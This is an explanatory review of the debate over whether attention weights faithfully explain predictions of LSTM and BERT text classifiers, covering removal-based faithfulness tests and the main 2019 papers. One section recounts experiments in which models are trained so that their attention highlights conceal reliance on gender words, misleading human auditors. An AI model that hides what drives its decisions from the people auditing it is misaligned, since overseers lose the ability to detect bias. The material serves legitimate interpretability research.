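# Attention weights as explanations of sparse-attention transformers, and explanation by occlusion and masking

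## How a transformer classifies a text, and what an explanation of its prediction must do

A text classifier returns one of a fixed set of labels, such as "spam" or "not spam", along with a probability for each label. Many text classifiers are transformers, a type of neural network that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer combines information from different words by attention, which computes, for each word, a weighted average of vectors representing all the words in the text. After the prediction, software often highlights the text according to these weights, with darker shading for higher weights, and presents the highlighting to the user as the reason for the label.

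Researchers have disagreed since 2019 about whether attention weights should be used to explain a model's predictions. The question is harder to answer for models built for long documents, such as Longformer and BigBird, which compute weights for only some pairs of words. Occlusion methods instead remove parts of the text and measure how much the prediction changes.

These classifiers are much smaller than today's generative models, but they are still useful. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, lists them first among five families of models for quick, bounded decisions. He estimates that a specialised model can answer in 10 to 70 milliseconds, while a large generative model typically takes between half a second and five seconds.

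### From a sentence to a label

A classifier that sorts reviews into positive and negative might be given the review "The film was not dull". The standard design for such a classifier comes from Google's BERT model. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018, *BERT*) trained the model on books and Wikipedia, then adapted it to particular tasks with labelled examples.

A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000. It adds a special classification token (CLS in most papers) at the front and a separator at the end, so if each of the five words here is one token, there are seven in total. The model then looks up a learned vector for each token, its embedding, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position and a third that marks which sentence it belongs to. In the smaller version of BERT, each of these vectors has 768 numbers.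 At this stage, the vector for "dull" does not reflect the "not" in front of it.

The seven vectors pass through twelve layers. Each layer has twelve parallel attention heads, followed by a small feed-forward network that transforms the vector at each position separately. Only attention, therefore, allows "not" to alter the vector at "dull", or either word to alter the vector at the classification token.

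A residual connection runs around both parts of the layer: the model adds the output of each part to the vector that went in, then rescales the sum (layer normalisation). In the notation of Lin, Wang and colleagues (2021), who surveyed transformer variants, the attention half of a layer turns the input $X$ into

$$H' = \mathrm{LayerNorm}(\mathrm{SelfAttention}(X) + X).$$

The second term matters for interpreting attention weights because it adds each position's old vector to the heads' output, whatever weights the heads have given that position.

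After the twelfth layer, the classifier uses only the final vector of the classification token, $C$. It multiplies $C$ by a learned matrix $W$, which has one row per label, and turns the resulting scores into probabilities, $\mathrm{softmax}(CW^{\top})$. If the scores are 2.0 for positive and −0.5 for negative, the probabilities are 0.92 and 0.08, and the label is "positive". $C$ must therefore contain all the information from the text that the label requires (*MaxPoolBERT*, 2025). It acquires this role through training, and Devlin and colleagues note that $C$ is not a meaningful representation of the sentence before the model is adapted to a task.

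### What an attention weight is

Inside one head, the model multiplies the incoming vector at each position by three learned matrices and gets three shorter vectors: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. To update position $i$, the head takes the dot product of $q_i$ with the key of every position $j$, divides by the square root of the key's length $d_k$, and applies the softmax function, which exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total:

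$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{m}\exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, v_j .$$

Vaswani and colleagues write this computation for all positions at once as $\mathrm{softmax}(QK^{\top}/\sqrt{d_k})\,V$. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ helps training, because dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and large scores push the softmax into a region where its gradients almost vanish.

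The attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$ is the share, between 0 and 1, that position $j$ receives when the head averages value vectors to produce its output $o_i$ for position $i$. This output depends on the values as well as the weights. The model then joins the outputs of all twelve heads and passes them through another learned matrix.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that in one head the classification token's scaled scores are 3 for "dull", 2 for "not", 1 for "film" and 0 for each of the other four tokens, including itself. The softmax turns these scores into weights of 0.59 for "dull", 0.22 for "not", 0.08 for "film" and about 0.03 for each of the other four. A highlight made from this head would mark "dull" most strongly, as the reason for a positive label.

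A highlight based on attention weights would also show very little of what the model computed. Seven tokens give 49 weights per head, and twelve layers of twelve heads give 7,056 in all. At BERT's limit of 512 tokens, the count is close to 38 million. Whoever draws the highlight has to pick one row of one head or average over several. The classification token's row is a natural choice, since that token's vector decides the label, but one must still choose a head or average over heads. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) considers that an auditor of BERT might either average the weights over heads or look head by head for the largest.

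### Why people read the weights as reasons

Attention weights are appealing as explanations partly because the weights in a row are never negative and sum to one. They therefore look like shares of responsibility for the decision, with 59 per cent going to "dull" and 22 per cent to "not". They also need no extra computation, because the model already computes them to make its prediction. In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) accept that attention conveniently gives one weight per token in a single forward pass, but they think this is a poor reason to use it as an explanation. The main alternative at the time needed one more backward pass and about one line of code.

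The word "attention" also encourages people to treat the weights as explanations. Pruthi and colleagues trace this habit to a loose intuition that the weights show what a model "focuses on", and they quote an earlier audit of gender bias in occupation classifiers that took the weights to indicate the most predictive tokens. Vaswani and colleagues themselves had suggested, as a side benefit, that self-attention "could yield more interpretable models".

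Individual examples can also be very persuasive. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) reproduces one from the early debate. A model processes two sentences, one in which John travelled to the garden and one in which Sandra did, and the question of where Sandra is. The largest attention weight falls on "garden" in Sandra's sentence. It is hard not to conclude that the model found the answer there. The paper also cites a survey in which clinicians described explainability as a means to justify their decisions, and a highlight that merely looks right is unsuitable for that purpose.

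### Faithful and plausible

A highlight shows importance scores. An importance score is a number meant to measure how much a token or block of text mattered to one prediction. Attention weights can serve as importance scores, and so can the output of many other methods. They all reduce a non-linear computation to one number per token, which works best when tokens contribute independently of each other. The tokens in "not dull" don't contribute independently, because "not" reverses the meaning of "dull".

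In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two qualities that such scores may have. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, which in practice means how well it matches what they consider good evidence. In their worst case, a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's reasoning.

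Pruthi and colleagues built a case of this kind on purpose. They trained classifiers to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies, having first thinned out the female surgeons and male physicians tenfold so that words like "she" and "Mr." helped to predict the label. A recurrent network with a single attention layer (an older design than the transformer) scored 96.4 per cent with the gender words in place and 93.3 per cent without them. On average it gave those words half of its attention weight. The researchers then retrained it with a penalty that grows with the weight on gender words,

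$$-\lambda \log(1 - \alpha^{\top} m),$$

where $m$ is 1 at each gender word and 0 elsewhere, and $\lambda$ sets the strength. At $\lambda = 0.1$ the gender words' share fell from 50.3 per cent to 0.08 per cent. Accuracy stayed at 96.4 per cent, which the network could not reach without those words.

A highlight drawn from the retrained network leaves the "Ms." in "Ms. X practices medicine in Memphis" unmarked. This makes the decision look fair, and participants in the human study believed it was. The experiment shows that attention weights can fail to reflect which words a prediction depends on, without a drop in accuracy that would reveal the mismatch. It does not show that ordinary highlights mislead, because ordinary classifiers are not trained with the penalty used here.

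Asking users whether an explanation helps them would not catch this either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the content-word highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights would be unrelated to how the classifier reached its label. People also cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation.

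### Measuring faithfulness by removal

What remains is to treat the highlight as a claim about the model and test it. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people have marked the supporting passages, gave two such tests the form most later work uses. Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability the model gives to its predicted label $j$ for the text $x$, and let $r$ be the tokens that the explanation selects. Then

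$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j .$$

Comprehensiveness is the fall in the prediction when the selected text is gone, and a high value is good. Sufficiency is the fall when only the selected text is left, and here a low value is good. (Some authors flip the second scale. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, subtract the fall from 1, so that high is good on both.)

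The film review shows why one test is not enough. The model gave the full sentence a positive score of 0.92. Suppose it gives 0.35 to "The film was not" and 0.04 to "dull" alone. Selecting only "dull" then gives a good comprehensiveness of 0.57 but a very poor sufficiency of 0.88. The positive prediction depends on the word, but the model classifies the word alone as negative. If the model gives 0.55 to "The film was" and 0.90 to "not dull", selecting "not dull" gives a comprehensiveness of 0.37 and a sufficiency of 0.02.

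Importance scores are continuous, so an evaluator must first use them to select tokens. DeYoung and colleagues either take the top $k$ tokens, with $k$ set to the average length of the human highlights in the dataset, or repeat the test with the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens and average the results.

On these measures, the more plausible of two explanations can be the less faithful one in ordinary models too. For film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues ran BERT with a recurrent network and one attention layer on top. They compared its attention weights with LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the classifier's predictions on altered copies of the text. Attention agreed better with the human highlights (an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.417, against 0.280 for LIME), but LIME had the higher comprehensiveness (0.187 against 0.129). On two of the seven datasets, one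 for checking claims and one for judging whether one sentence follows from another, LIME scored higher on both measures.

Both tests have weaknesses. Carton and colleagues applied them to human highlights, which often scored badly. In five of six datasets, the highlights were less sufficient for RoBERTa, a stronger relative of BERT, than for logistic regression or a random forest. They also describe a classifier of abusive comments that returns "no attack" even for an empty text, so an empty highlight on a harmless comment counts as almost perfectly sufficient. They propose rescaling each score by the gap between the model's output on the full text and its output on an empty one. Without a correction like this, the scores can rank explanations of one model on one text, but comparisons across models mean little.

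The scores can also be gamed. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) reports that an added procedure raised the comprehensiveness score of attention highlights from 0.13 to 0.61 on one dataset, while the classifier's F1 score, a measure of its accuracy, stayed at 58.2.

Gradient-based importance scores, the usual alternative to attention weights, don't require removing tokens. A token's score is the length of the derivative of the model's output for the predicted label with respect to the token's embedding. It measures how sharply the output would respond to a small change in that embedding. Multiplying the derivative by the embedding estimates how much the token contributed to the output. Integrated gradients refines this estimate by averaging the derivative along a path from a blank input to the real one before multiplying.

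### The question in exact form

Does a high attention weight on a token mean that the prediction depended on that token?

Saying that a prediction depended on a token requires a comparison. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that a feature can only be called important relative to another input in which something uninformative replaces it. To highlight a token is therefore to claim that, for this model and this text, $m(x)_j$ would have been noticeably different if the token had been absent or neutral. Whether attention weights reveal something about grammar, or help a person work faster, are separate questions. Bastings and Filippova regard both as legitimate, though they reject attention as a measure of importance for people building models.

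People who use highlights often also rely on the converse, that a token with a low weight did not matter. An auditor looking for gender bias needs the converse to hold, but it fails in the surgeon experiment. Both claims can be useful even if they have exceptions. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation method to fail on some inputs, because an explanation is an approximation and loses information. They ask instead how faithful a method is on particular models, tasks and kinds of input.

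## The dispute over whether attention weights explain predictions

Most of the dispute goes back to three papers from 2019. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) concluded that attention weights mostly fail to show why a model made its prediction. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) independently reached a milder version of the same conclusion. *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) replied to Jain and Wallace, accepting part of their evidence and disputing the rest.

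The case against using attention weights as explanations has three premises. Weights that explain a prediction should agree with other measures of importance. Replacing them with very different weights should change the prediction. The inputs with the highest weights should decide the label, so removing those inputs should change it. A separate experiment tests each premise, and a set of weights could fail one test and pass the others.

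The experiments ran mostly on a simpler network than the transformer. A recurrent encoder, usually a bidirectional LSTM, reads the text word by word in both directions and produces one vector $h_t$ for each word, which reflects the word and its surroundings. One attention layer then gives each vector a weight $\alpha_t$, and the classifier works on the weighted average. With two labels, the whole last step is

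$$\hat y = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big) = \sigma\Big(\sum_t \alpha_t s_t\Big), \qquad s_t = \theta \cdot h_t ,$$

where $\theta$ is a learned vector and $\sigma$ squeezes the total into a probability. Every word therefore has two numbers, its weight $\alpha_t$ and a score $s_t$ for how far its vector would push the prediction on its own. A highlight shows only $\alpha_t$.

### Agreement with other measures

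Jain and Wallace trained such networks on seven two-label classification tasks, on question answering, and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. For each test text, they ranked the words by attention weight, by gradient, and by leave-one-out. Leave-one-out deletes one word, runs the model again and records the change in its output. They compared the rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A $\tau$ of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and 0.4 means they agree on 70 per cent of pairs.

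| Dataset | Average length (tokens) | Attention and gradients | Attention and leave-one-out | Attention and gradients, averaging encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film review sentences (SST) | 19 | 0.40 / 0.38 | 0.34 / 0.33 | 0.69 / 0.69 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 179 | 0.37 / 0.37 | 0.30 / 0.31 | 0.65 / 0.66 |
| Baseball or hockey (20 Newsgroups) | 115 | 0.08 / 0.13 | 0.05 / 0.14 | 0.65 / 0.66 |
| World or business news (AG News) | 36 | 0.42 / 0.35 | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.77 / 0.75 |
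| Diabetes in hospital notes | 1,858 | 0.47 / 0.38 | 0.44 / 0.38 | 0.68 / 0.68 |
| Type of anaemia in hospital notes | 2,188 | 0.42 / 0.43 | 0.42 / 0.44 | 0.81 / 0.81 |
| Questions on CNN articles | 761 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

The paired figures are means for the two labels. The last column shows results for a much simpler encoder that processes each word's embedding separately, so $h_t$ contains information only about word $t$. Agreement is much higher there. Jain and Wallace suspect that the recurrent encoder causes the lower agreement in the other columns, because each vector it produces may already contain information from every word, while the highlighting displays that vector's weight over a single word.

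Correlations of 0.3 or 0.4 may understate how well attention agrees with the other measures. Most words in a 179-word review hardly matter, and their order among themselves is close to arbitrary, which lowers $\tau$ however well the top words match. Jain and Wallace concede this, but answer that the same noise should also lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out. Those two still agree with each other better than either agrees with attention, by more than 0.2 on average (sentence inference is the exception). Jain and Wallace also leave open the possibility that attention picks out the same few top words as the other measures, which $\tau$ over the whole text would not reveal.

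A more basic objection is that neither gradients nor leave-one-out is a ground truth for importance. Chaszczewicz cites Neely and colleagues (2021), who found little correlation among several importance measures and argued that testing for agreement makes sense only if one of the measures is nearly ideal. This weakens the comparison with gradients more than the comparison with leave-one-out. If "the prediction depended on this word" means that the prediction would have been different without it, then leave-one-out measures that difference directly, though crudely, and attention weights that rank words differently measure it indirectly at best. Wiegreffe and Pinter call this part of the evidence convincing and do not re-examine it.

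### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace next tested whether the weights affected a trained network's output. They kept the word vectors $h_t$ fixed, shuffled the weights among the words 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. In one negative film review, most of the weight falls on "waste", and the model's predicted probability of a positive review is 0.01. Shuffling changed that probability by a median of 0.006. The output also changed little for many other texts in their datasets, including some where one word had held a large share of the weight.

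They then searched for the most misleading weights they could find. For each text, an optimiser looked for weights $\tilde\alpha$ as far as possible from the original $\alpha$, under the condition that the output moved by no more than $\epsilon$:

$$\max_{\tilde\alpha}\ \mathrm{JSD}(\tilde\alpha, \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{TVD}\big(\hat y(\tilde\alpha), \hat y(\alpha)\big) \le \epsilon .$$

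JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures the distance between two sets of weights and cannot exceed 0.69. TVD, the total variation distance, is the difference in probability when there are two labels. *Attention Is Not Explanation* sets $\epsilon$, the largest TVD allowed, to 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering. For many texts, the search found weights whose JSD from the original weights was close to the upper limit. In the film review, the new weights moved the highlight from "waste" to "was", and the output stayed at 0.01.

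The formula for $\hat y$ helps explain how different weights can give the same output. In an invented example, a three-word text has scores $s_t$ of −6, −4.6 and −3. Putting all the weight on the second word gives an output of 0.01, and so does putting 53 per cent on the first and 47 per cent on the third. In a text of 179 words, 178 weights can vary freely, and the output fixes only one linear combination of them. If the scores are all equal, any weights give the same output. Bastings and Filippova cite Mohankumar and colleagues (2020), who found that an LSTM's vectors tend to be very similar to each other, and that training the encoder to keep them apart produces weights whose removal flips decisions more easily.

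The diabetes notes gave different results. When the model classified a patient as diabetic, shuffling the attention weights changed the output a great deal, and the optimiser had difficulty finding very different weights that gave nearly the same output. Jain and Wallace attribute this to a few words that nearly determine the label on their own. Attention may therefore be a fair guide when a label depends on a few words, though one would want to know in advance that a task is of that kind.

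The shuffling shows that the prediction did not depend on the vector for "waste" having its original weight, which is evidence against reading that weight as the cause. The prediction could still have depended entirely on the word itself. The experiments applied the shuffled weights to vectors that the encoder had computed with "waste" in the review, and the encoder may have spread the word's influence to the vectors of neighbouring words.

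### The reply of Wiegreffe and Pinter

Wiegreffe and Pinter object that Jain and Wallace never exhibited a model that would produce their alternative weights. A trained attention layer computes its weights from the word vectors, and its parameters are learned together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace bypassed this computation and picked new weights separately for each text, though they had acknowledged that these weights might be unlikely under the attention layer. Pruthi and colleagues, who are on the other side of the dispute, make the same complaint, arguing that no one would be misled by weights that no model outputs. Jain and Wallace also did not report how much attention weights vary between ordinary trained models, which one needs to know before calling a difference large.

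Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore propose four tests, and they tried them on LSTM classifiers for six of the same datasets.

They first fixed the attention weights so that every word got an equal share, and retrained the rest of the network. If the model does as well this way, attention was contributing nothing and there is nothing to explain. The F1 score fell from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes and from 0.938 to 0.899 for anaemia. It barely changed for the two news datasets (0.964 to 0.960 for AG News, 0.942 to 0.934 for 20 Newsgroups), so they dropped both, remarking that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". This removes the worst correlations in the table above, those for baseball and hockey. The score for sentences from film reviews fell by only 0.009, and they kept that dataset as a borderline case.

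*Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) suggests why attention is so dispensable here. When a model reads a single text, it has no question or second sentence to compare each word with. The weight of a word then depends on its own vector and the normalisation, so the attention layer is a gate that turns some words up and others down. With two texts, or in translation, the weights also depend on the other text, and the paper argues that they mean more. Jain and Wallace's results only partly support this. Randomly shuffling the weights did change predictions in question answering on CNN articles, as Wiegreffe and Pinter note, but the weights' correlations with gradients and leave-one-out scores there were among the lowest. The argument also does little to defend attention as an explanation in text classification, because it denies the weights any explanatory value when a model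 classifies a single text.

Wiegreffe and Pinter next measured how much attention weights vary between training runs, by training eight copies of the network from different random starting points. The copies produced similar weights on the film review sentences but widely different ones on notes without diabetes. This makes the weights far from the original that Jain and Wallace had found for those notes look less impressive. The variation could also count against attention as an explanation. If two equally good networks highlight different words in the same note, a reader who sees one network's highlights learns only about that training run. But the two networks may depend on different words, in which case both highlights could be right.

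In the test they call a diagnostic, they took the weights from the LSTM and imposed them on a simpler network that handles each word separately. If the weights single out useful words, the simpler network should profit from them. The results are F1 scores:

| Weights imposed on the simpler network | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
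| Learned by the simpler network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from an adversarially trained LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On all four datasets, the simpler network predicts labels better with the LSTM's weights than with equal weights or weights it learns on its own. The LSTM's weights are therefore far from arbitrary, and they pick out words that help to predict the label. But the LSTM itself may not have relied on those words, because its classifier works on vectors that mix information from many words.

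The last row comes from the fourth test, which is the direct answer to Jain and Wallace. Instead of altering weights text by text, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second network $a$ to imitate the outputs of the original network $b$ while using different weights:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b) .$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is another measure of distance, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training pushes the weights away from the original ones. Such networks exist. On IMDB, one kept an F1 of 0.905, as good as the original's, with weights at an average JSD of 0.615 from the original ones. On diabetes, F1 did not fall at a JSD of 0.409 but dropped to 0.690 at a JSD of 0.646. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that weights are easy to manipulate on most of these datasets, though considerably less easy than the text-by-text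 search had suggested. They put more emphasis on the last row of the table, which shows that the adversarial weights are poor guides on every dataset except anaemia.

Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that two different highlights can both explain one prediction, because attention offers "an" explanation, which need not be the only one. A classifier can combine its word vectors in many ways to reach the same output, but the existence of other ways does not make the one it used a false explanation. They add that whether an explanation should be unique depends on its purpose. A plausible account need not be unique, but someone who wants to know what the model relied on has reason to demand uniqueness, and for that purpose they accept that their own results "should provide pause".

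This concession matters more than the defence when a highlight is meant to show which words a prediction depends on. Several words can all be necessary to a prediction, or no single word may be, and more than one highlight can be correct. But each highlighted word must still be tested by removing it, and being part of one possible explanation among many does not help it pass. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), a recent defence of attention in practice, repeats the "an explanation" argument for a classifier that weighs the sentences of a legal case, but also deletes the sentences with the highest weights to see whether the predictions change.

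### Removing the highest weights

Serrano and Smith had built their whole study on that kind of deletion, but at a different place. They set some attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and reran only the final classification step. Because the encoder had already run, the test checks only whether a weight reflects the importance of a word's vector, which is a weaker requirement than reflecting the importance of the word itself. They regard this test as the lowest standard that attention could be expected to meet.

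Their main model, a hierarchical attention network, assigns weights to the words within each sentence and then to the sentences, and they tested the sentence weights. They also trained "flat" versions with a single layer of weights over all the words. The texts were questions from Yahoo Answers and reviews from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp, and each dataset had five or ten possible labels.

Removing the sentence with the highest weight nearly always changed the output more than removing a random one, and in the exceptions the two sentences' weights tended to be close. This favours attention as an explanation, but the difference in effect was often near zero, even where the top weight exceeded the random one by 0.4. Depending on the dataset, only the top sentence's removal changed the label in 8 to 12 per cent of texts, and neither removal changed it in 84 to 90 per cent. Part of the reason may be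 redundancy, which would not count against attention. For example, a question about sport can mention sport in several sentences, any one of which is enough to classify it.

Serrano and Smith therefore kept removing items in ranked order, starting from the top, until the label changed. A good ranking should require few removals. They compared attention with a random order, with the gradient of the winning label's probability with respect to each weight, and with the product of gradient and weight. Attention usually needed fewer removals than the random order. But in ten of the sixteen models with an encoder, the gradient order needed fewer removals than attention for more than half of the texts, and in all sixteen it needed fewer at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more.

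The comparison slightly favors gradients, because a gradient with respect to a weight estimates what the test measures, which is the effect of shrinking that weight. It is harder to explain away how many weights had to be removed before the label changed. The flat recurrent models spread their weights over texts that were often hundreds of words long, and the label often stayed the same until a large fraction of the weights had been removed. The five words with the highest weights in such a text may therefore be words the model didn't need.

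As in Jain and Wallace's results, the encoder made a large difference. When Serrano and Smith replaced the recurrent encoder with one that mixes in only two neighbours on either side, the flat models changed their labels much sooner. With no encoder at all, the fraction they had to remove dropped again, and attention did about as well as gradients or better. This suggests using a model that doesn't mix words before weighing them. However, the flat models without an encoder were three to six percentage points less accurate than the recurrent ones, and they could tell "not dull" from "dull" only by the average of the separate words.

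"Is Attention Interpretable?" concludes that attention "noisily predicts" the importance of inputs. The paper acknowledges that its tests did not cover self-attention, several heads at once, or any layer but the last.

### Models that hide what they use

The objection about weights that no model produces does not apply to Pruthi and colleagues' work, because their retrained classifiers compute the misleading weights themselves. The surgeon experiment used a recurrent network, which can pass information about "she" to neighbouring words before the attention layer. Pruthi and colleagues confirmed that this happens in a task where pronouns alone determine the label. When they set the weights on the pronouns to zero after training, the recurrent network still got more than 99 per cent of the labels right. The accuracy of a model that applies attention directly to word embeddings fell to about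 50 per cent.

They also tested BERT, where they closed that route by blocking attention between the words to be hidden and all the other words in every layer, and by letting no token attend to the classification token. The classification token could still attend to everything. In one task, BERT had to classify the sentiment of a film review joined to an irrelevant sentence from Wikipedia. Its accuracy was 50.4 per cent without the review and 90.8 per cent with it. After ordinary training, the head that attended most to the review put 96.2 per cent of its weight there. After training with the penalty, no head put more than 0.01 per cent there, and accuracy was 90.7 per cent.

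A word with a tiny attention weight can still affect the prediction if its vector is very long, because a head's output is a sum of vectors multiplied by their weights. Pruthi and colleagues observed this in their model without an encoder, where the embeddings of the hidden words grew as their weights shrank. That evidence comes from the simpler model, and the mechanism in BERT may be different. Their method also did not always work. On the same sentiment task, the recurrent network's accuracy fell from 76.9 to about 60 per cent as its attention to the review fell.

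In a small study of how people read these highlights, three graduate students saw 50 biographies with each kind of highlight and judged whether gender had influenced the prediction. They thought it had for 66 per cent of the predictions with the original weights and for none with the manipulated ones. They also rated, from 1 to 4, how far they believed that the highlighted words drove the predictions. The original highlights scored 3.00 and the manipulated ones 2.67. Weights trained by Wiegreffe and Pinter's method, which tended to concentrate on a single uninformative word, scored 1.00. Highlights stayed believable when they left out only a few chosen words, but not when they were merely different from the original.

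### Why not use a method made for the purpose?

Bastings and Filippova think the dispute has been about the wrong thing. Most of the papers are about which input words mattered most to a prediction, and the explanation's intended user is usually, if only implicitly, the model's developer. Saliency methods, which they take to include gradients, occlusion and methods that pass the prediction score backwards through the network layer by layer, are designed to answer that question. These methods follow the computation from the word embeddings to the output. An attention weight reflects one point along the way, where the vectors may already contain information from other words. Bastings and Filippova also find it ironic that researchers keep judging attention by how well it matches gradients, when they could use the gradients.

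Critics of using attention as an explanation also cite evidence from translation, where people first drew attention maps. Ding and colleagues (2019) found that saliency methods matched words with their translations better than attention did.

The argument is persuasive, but it concerns what the methods are for. It doesn't show that any particular saliency method is faithful, and Bastings and Filippova are careful not to endorse one. They note that some saliency methods give unreliable results, and that the probability may drop after a word is removed only because the damaged text is unusual input for the model. So a developer has good reason to start with saliency rather than attention, but still has to check the result.

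Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, asked whether even faithful highlights help people. They divided 180 students into nine groups. One group saw only images and a model's predictions, and the other eight also saw an explanation. Everyone then judged which images the model would get right. The groups with highlighted images did no better than the group with no explanation. People who saw which concepts had mattered (stripes, say), or what change to the image would have altered the decision, did significantly better. Participants rated the usefulness of the highlights between 1.5 and 2.1 on a scale from 0 to 9, and that of the other explanations between 6.1 and 7.4.

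Despite the paper's title, the experiment used no attention weights, so it has no bearing on whether they are faithful. The model was VGG-16, an image classifier with no attention layer of the kind at issue here, and it identified birds. "Attention" in this paper means any heat map over an image, and one of the five kinds came from LIME, which hides parts of the image and measures how the prediction changes. If the result carries over to text at all, it counts against coloured highlights as a way of informing people, whether they come from attention weights or occlusion.

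### From recurrent networks to transformers

*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) describes the debate as unresolved, with no definitive theoretical support for either side. The experiments cover a narrower range of models than the debate might suggest. Jain and Wallace drew their firm conclusions about bidirectional LSTMs, Wiegreffe and Pinter worked with the same design, and Serrano and Smith tested recurrent and convolutional encoders. In all of these models, the tested layer had one weight per word or sentence. Pruthi and colleagues did include transformers in their experiments, as did *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, which also examines BERT on single texts and on pairs of texts. DeYoung and colleagues compared LIME with attention weights from the separate layer on top of BERT, which provide little evidence about BERT's own heads.

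Later summaries tend to omit this limit. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of explanation methods, argues that attention is not enough for transformers because different weights can produce nearly identical predictions. The text-by-text searches behind that claim used recurrent networks and cannot simply be repeated on a transformer. In a network with a single attention layer, an experimenter can replace the weights without changing any word vector. In BERT, new weights in one layer, such as the third, change the vectors that enter the next and therefore the weights in all later layers, so the original experiment keeps its meaning only in the last layer.

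A $\tau$ of 0.37 in an LSTM is also no reason to expect the same value in a transformer, and it is unclear which of the transformer's weights to correlate. In the surgeon task, before any manipulation, an auditor could honestly report that BERT's classification token gave gender words 13.9 per cent of its weight, the average over the heads, or 99.7 per cent, the highest for any single head.

Part of Wiegreffe and Pinter's defence of attention also does not carry over to transformers. An LSTM with equal attention weights can still connect "not" to "dull" through its recurrent connections, so they could set aside tasks where attention was not needed. A transformer has no other way to move information between positions, so it always needs attention, though it may not need every head. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes two 2019 studies that removed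 heads from transformers. Michel and colleagues found that the heads with the highest average weights were not necessarily the most important for the task. Voita and colleagues found that heads which put high weights on adjacent tokens were among the least important, while heads for rare words had lower average weights but were essential for unusual inputs. These findings are similar to Serrano and Smith's result, but apply to whole heads rather than words.

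The objection about mixing does carry over to transformers. Attention tracked importance well when each vector held one word and badly when an encoder had blended the words, and a transformer blends them again in every layer. The possibility of deception also carries over, because Pruthi and colleagues demonstrated it in BERT. A near-zero weight from the classification token does not prove that the model left a word unused. For ordinary transformers, which nobody has trained to hide anything, the experiments on recurrent models give reason to suspect attention highlights but no estimate of how often they are wrong. Current defenders make weaker claims for attention weights than earlier defenders did. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) justifies using the weights when the aim is "architectural faithfulness", and even then combines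 them with established explanation methods.

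## Why an attention weight is not a token's contribution

Highlighting the fourth token according to the attention weight on position 4 treats attention to a position as the contribution of the token that started there. In a model with several layers, the two can differ for four reasons: positions come to mix information from many tokens, value vectors differ in length, much of the information bypasses the weights, and different weights can produce exactly the same output.

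### Positions blend tokens

Suppose a model has two attention layers. In the first, every position gives one third of its weight to itself and one third to each neighbour. In the second, the classification token gives 0.6 to position 3, 0.4 to position 5 and nothing to position 4. Assume for now that the model only averages vectors in this way.

After the first layer, position 3 holds equal parts of tokens 2, 3 and 4, and position 5 holds equal parts of tokens 4, 5 and 6. Token 4 therefore reaches the final vector through both positions, and its share is 0.6 × ⅓ + 0.4 × ⅓ = ⅓.

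| Token | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer weight on its position | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Share of the final vector | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

Token 4 supplies more of the result than any other token, and a highlight of the last layer leaves it blank.

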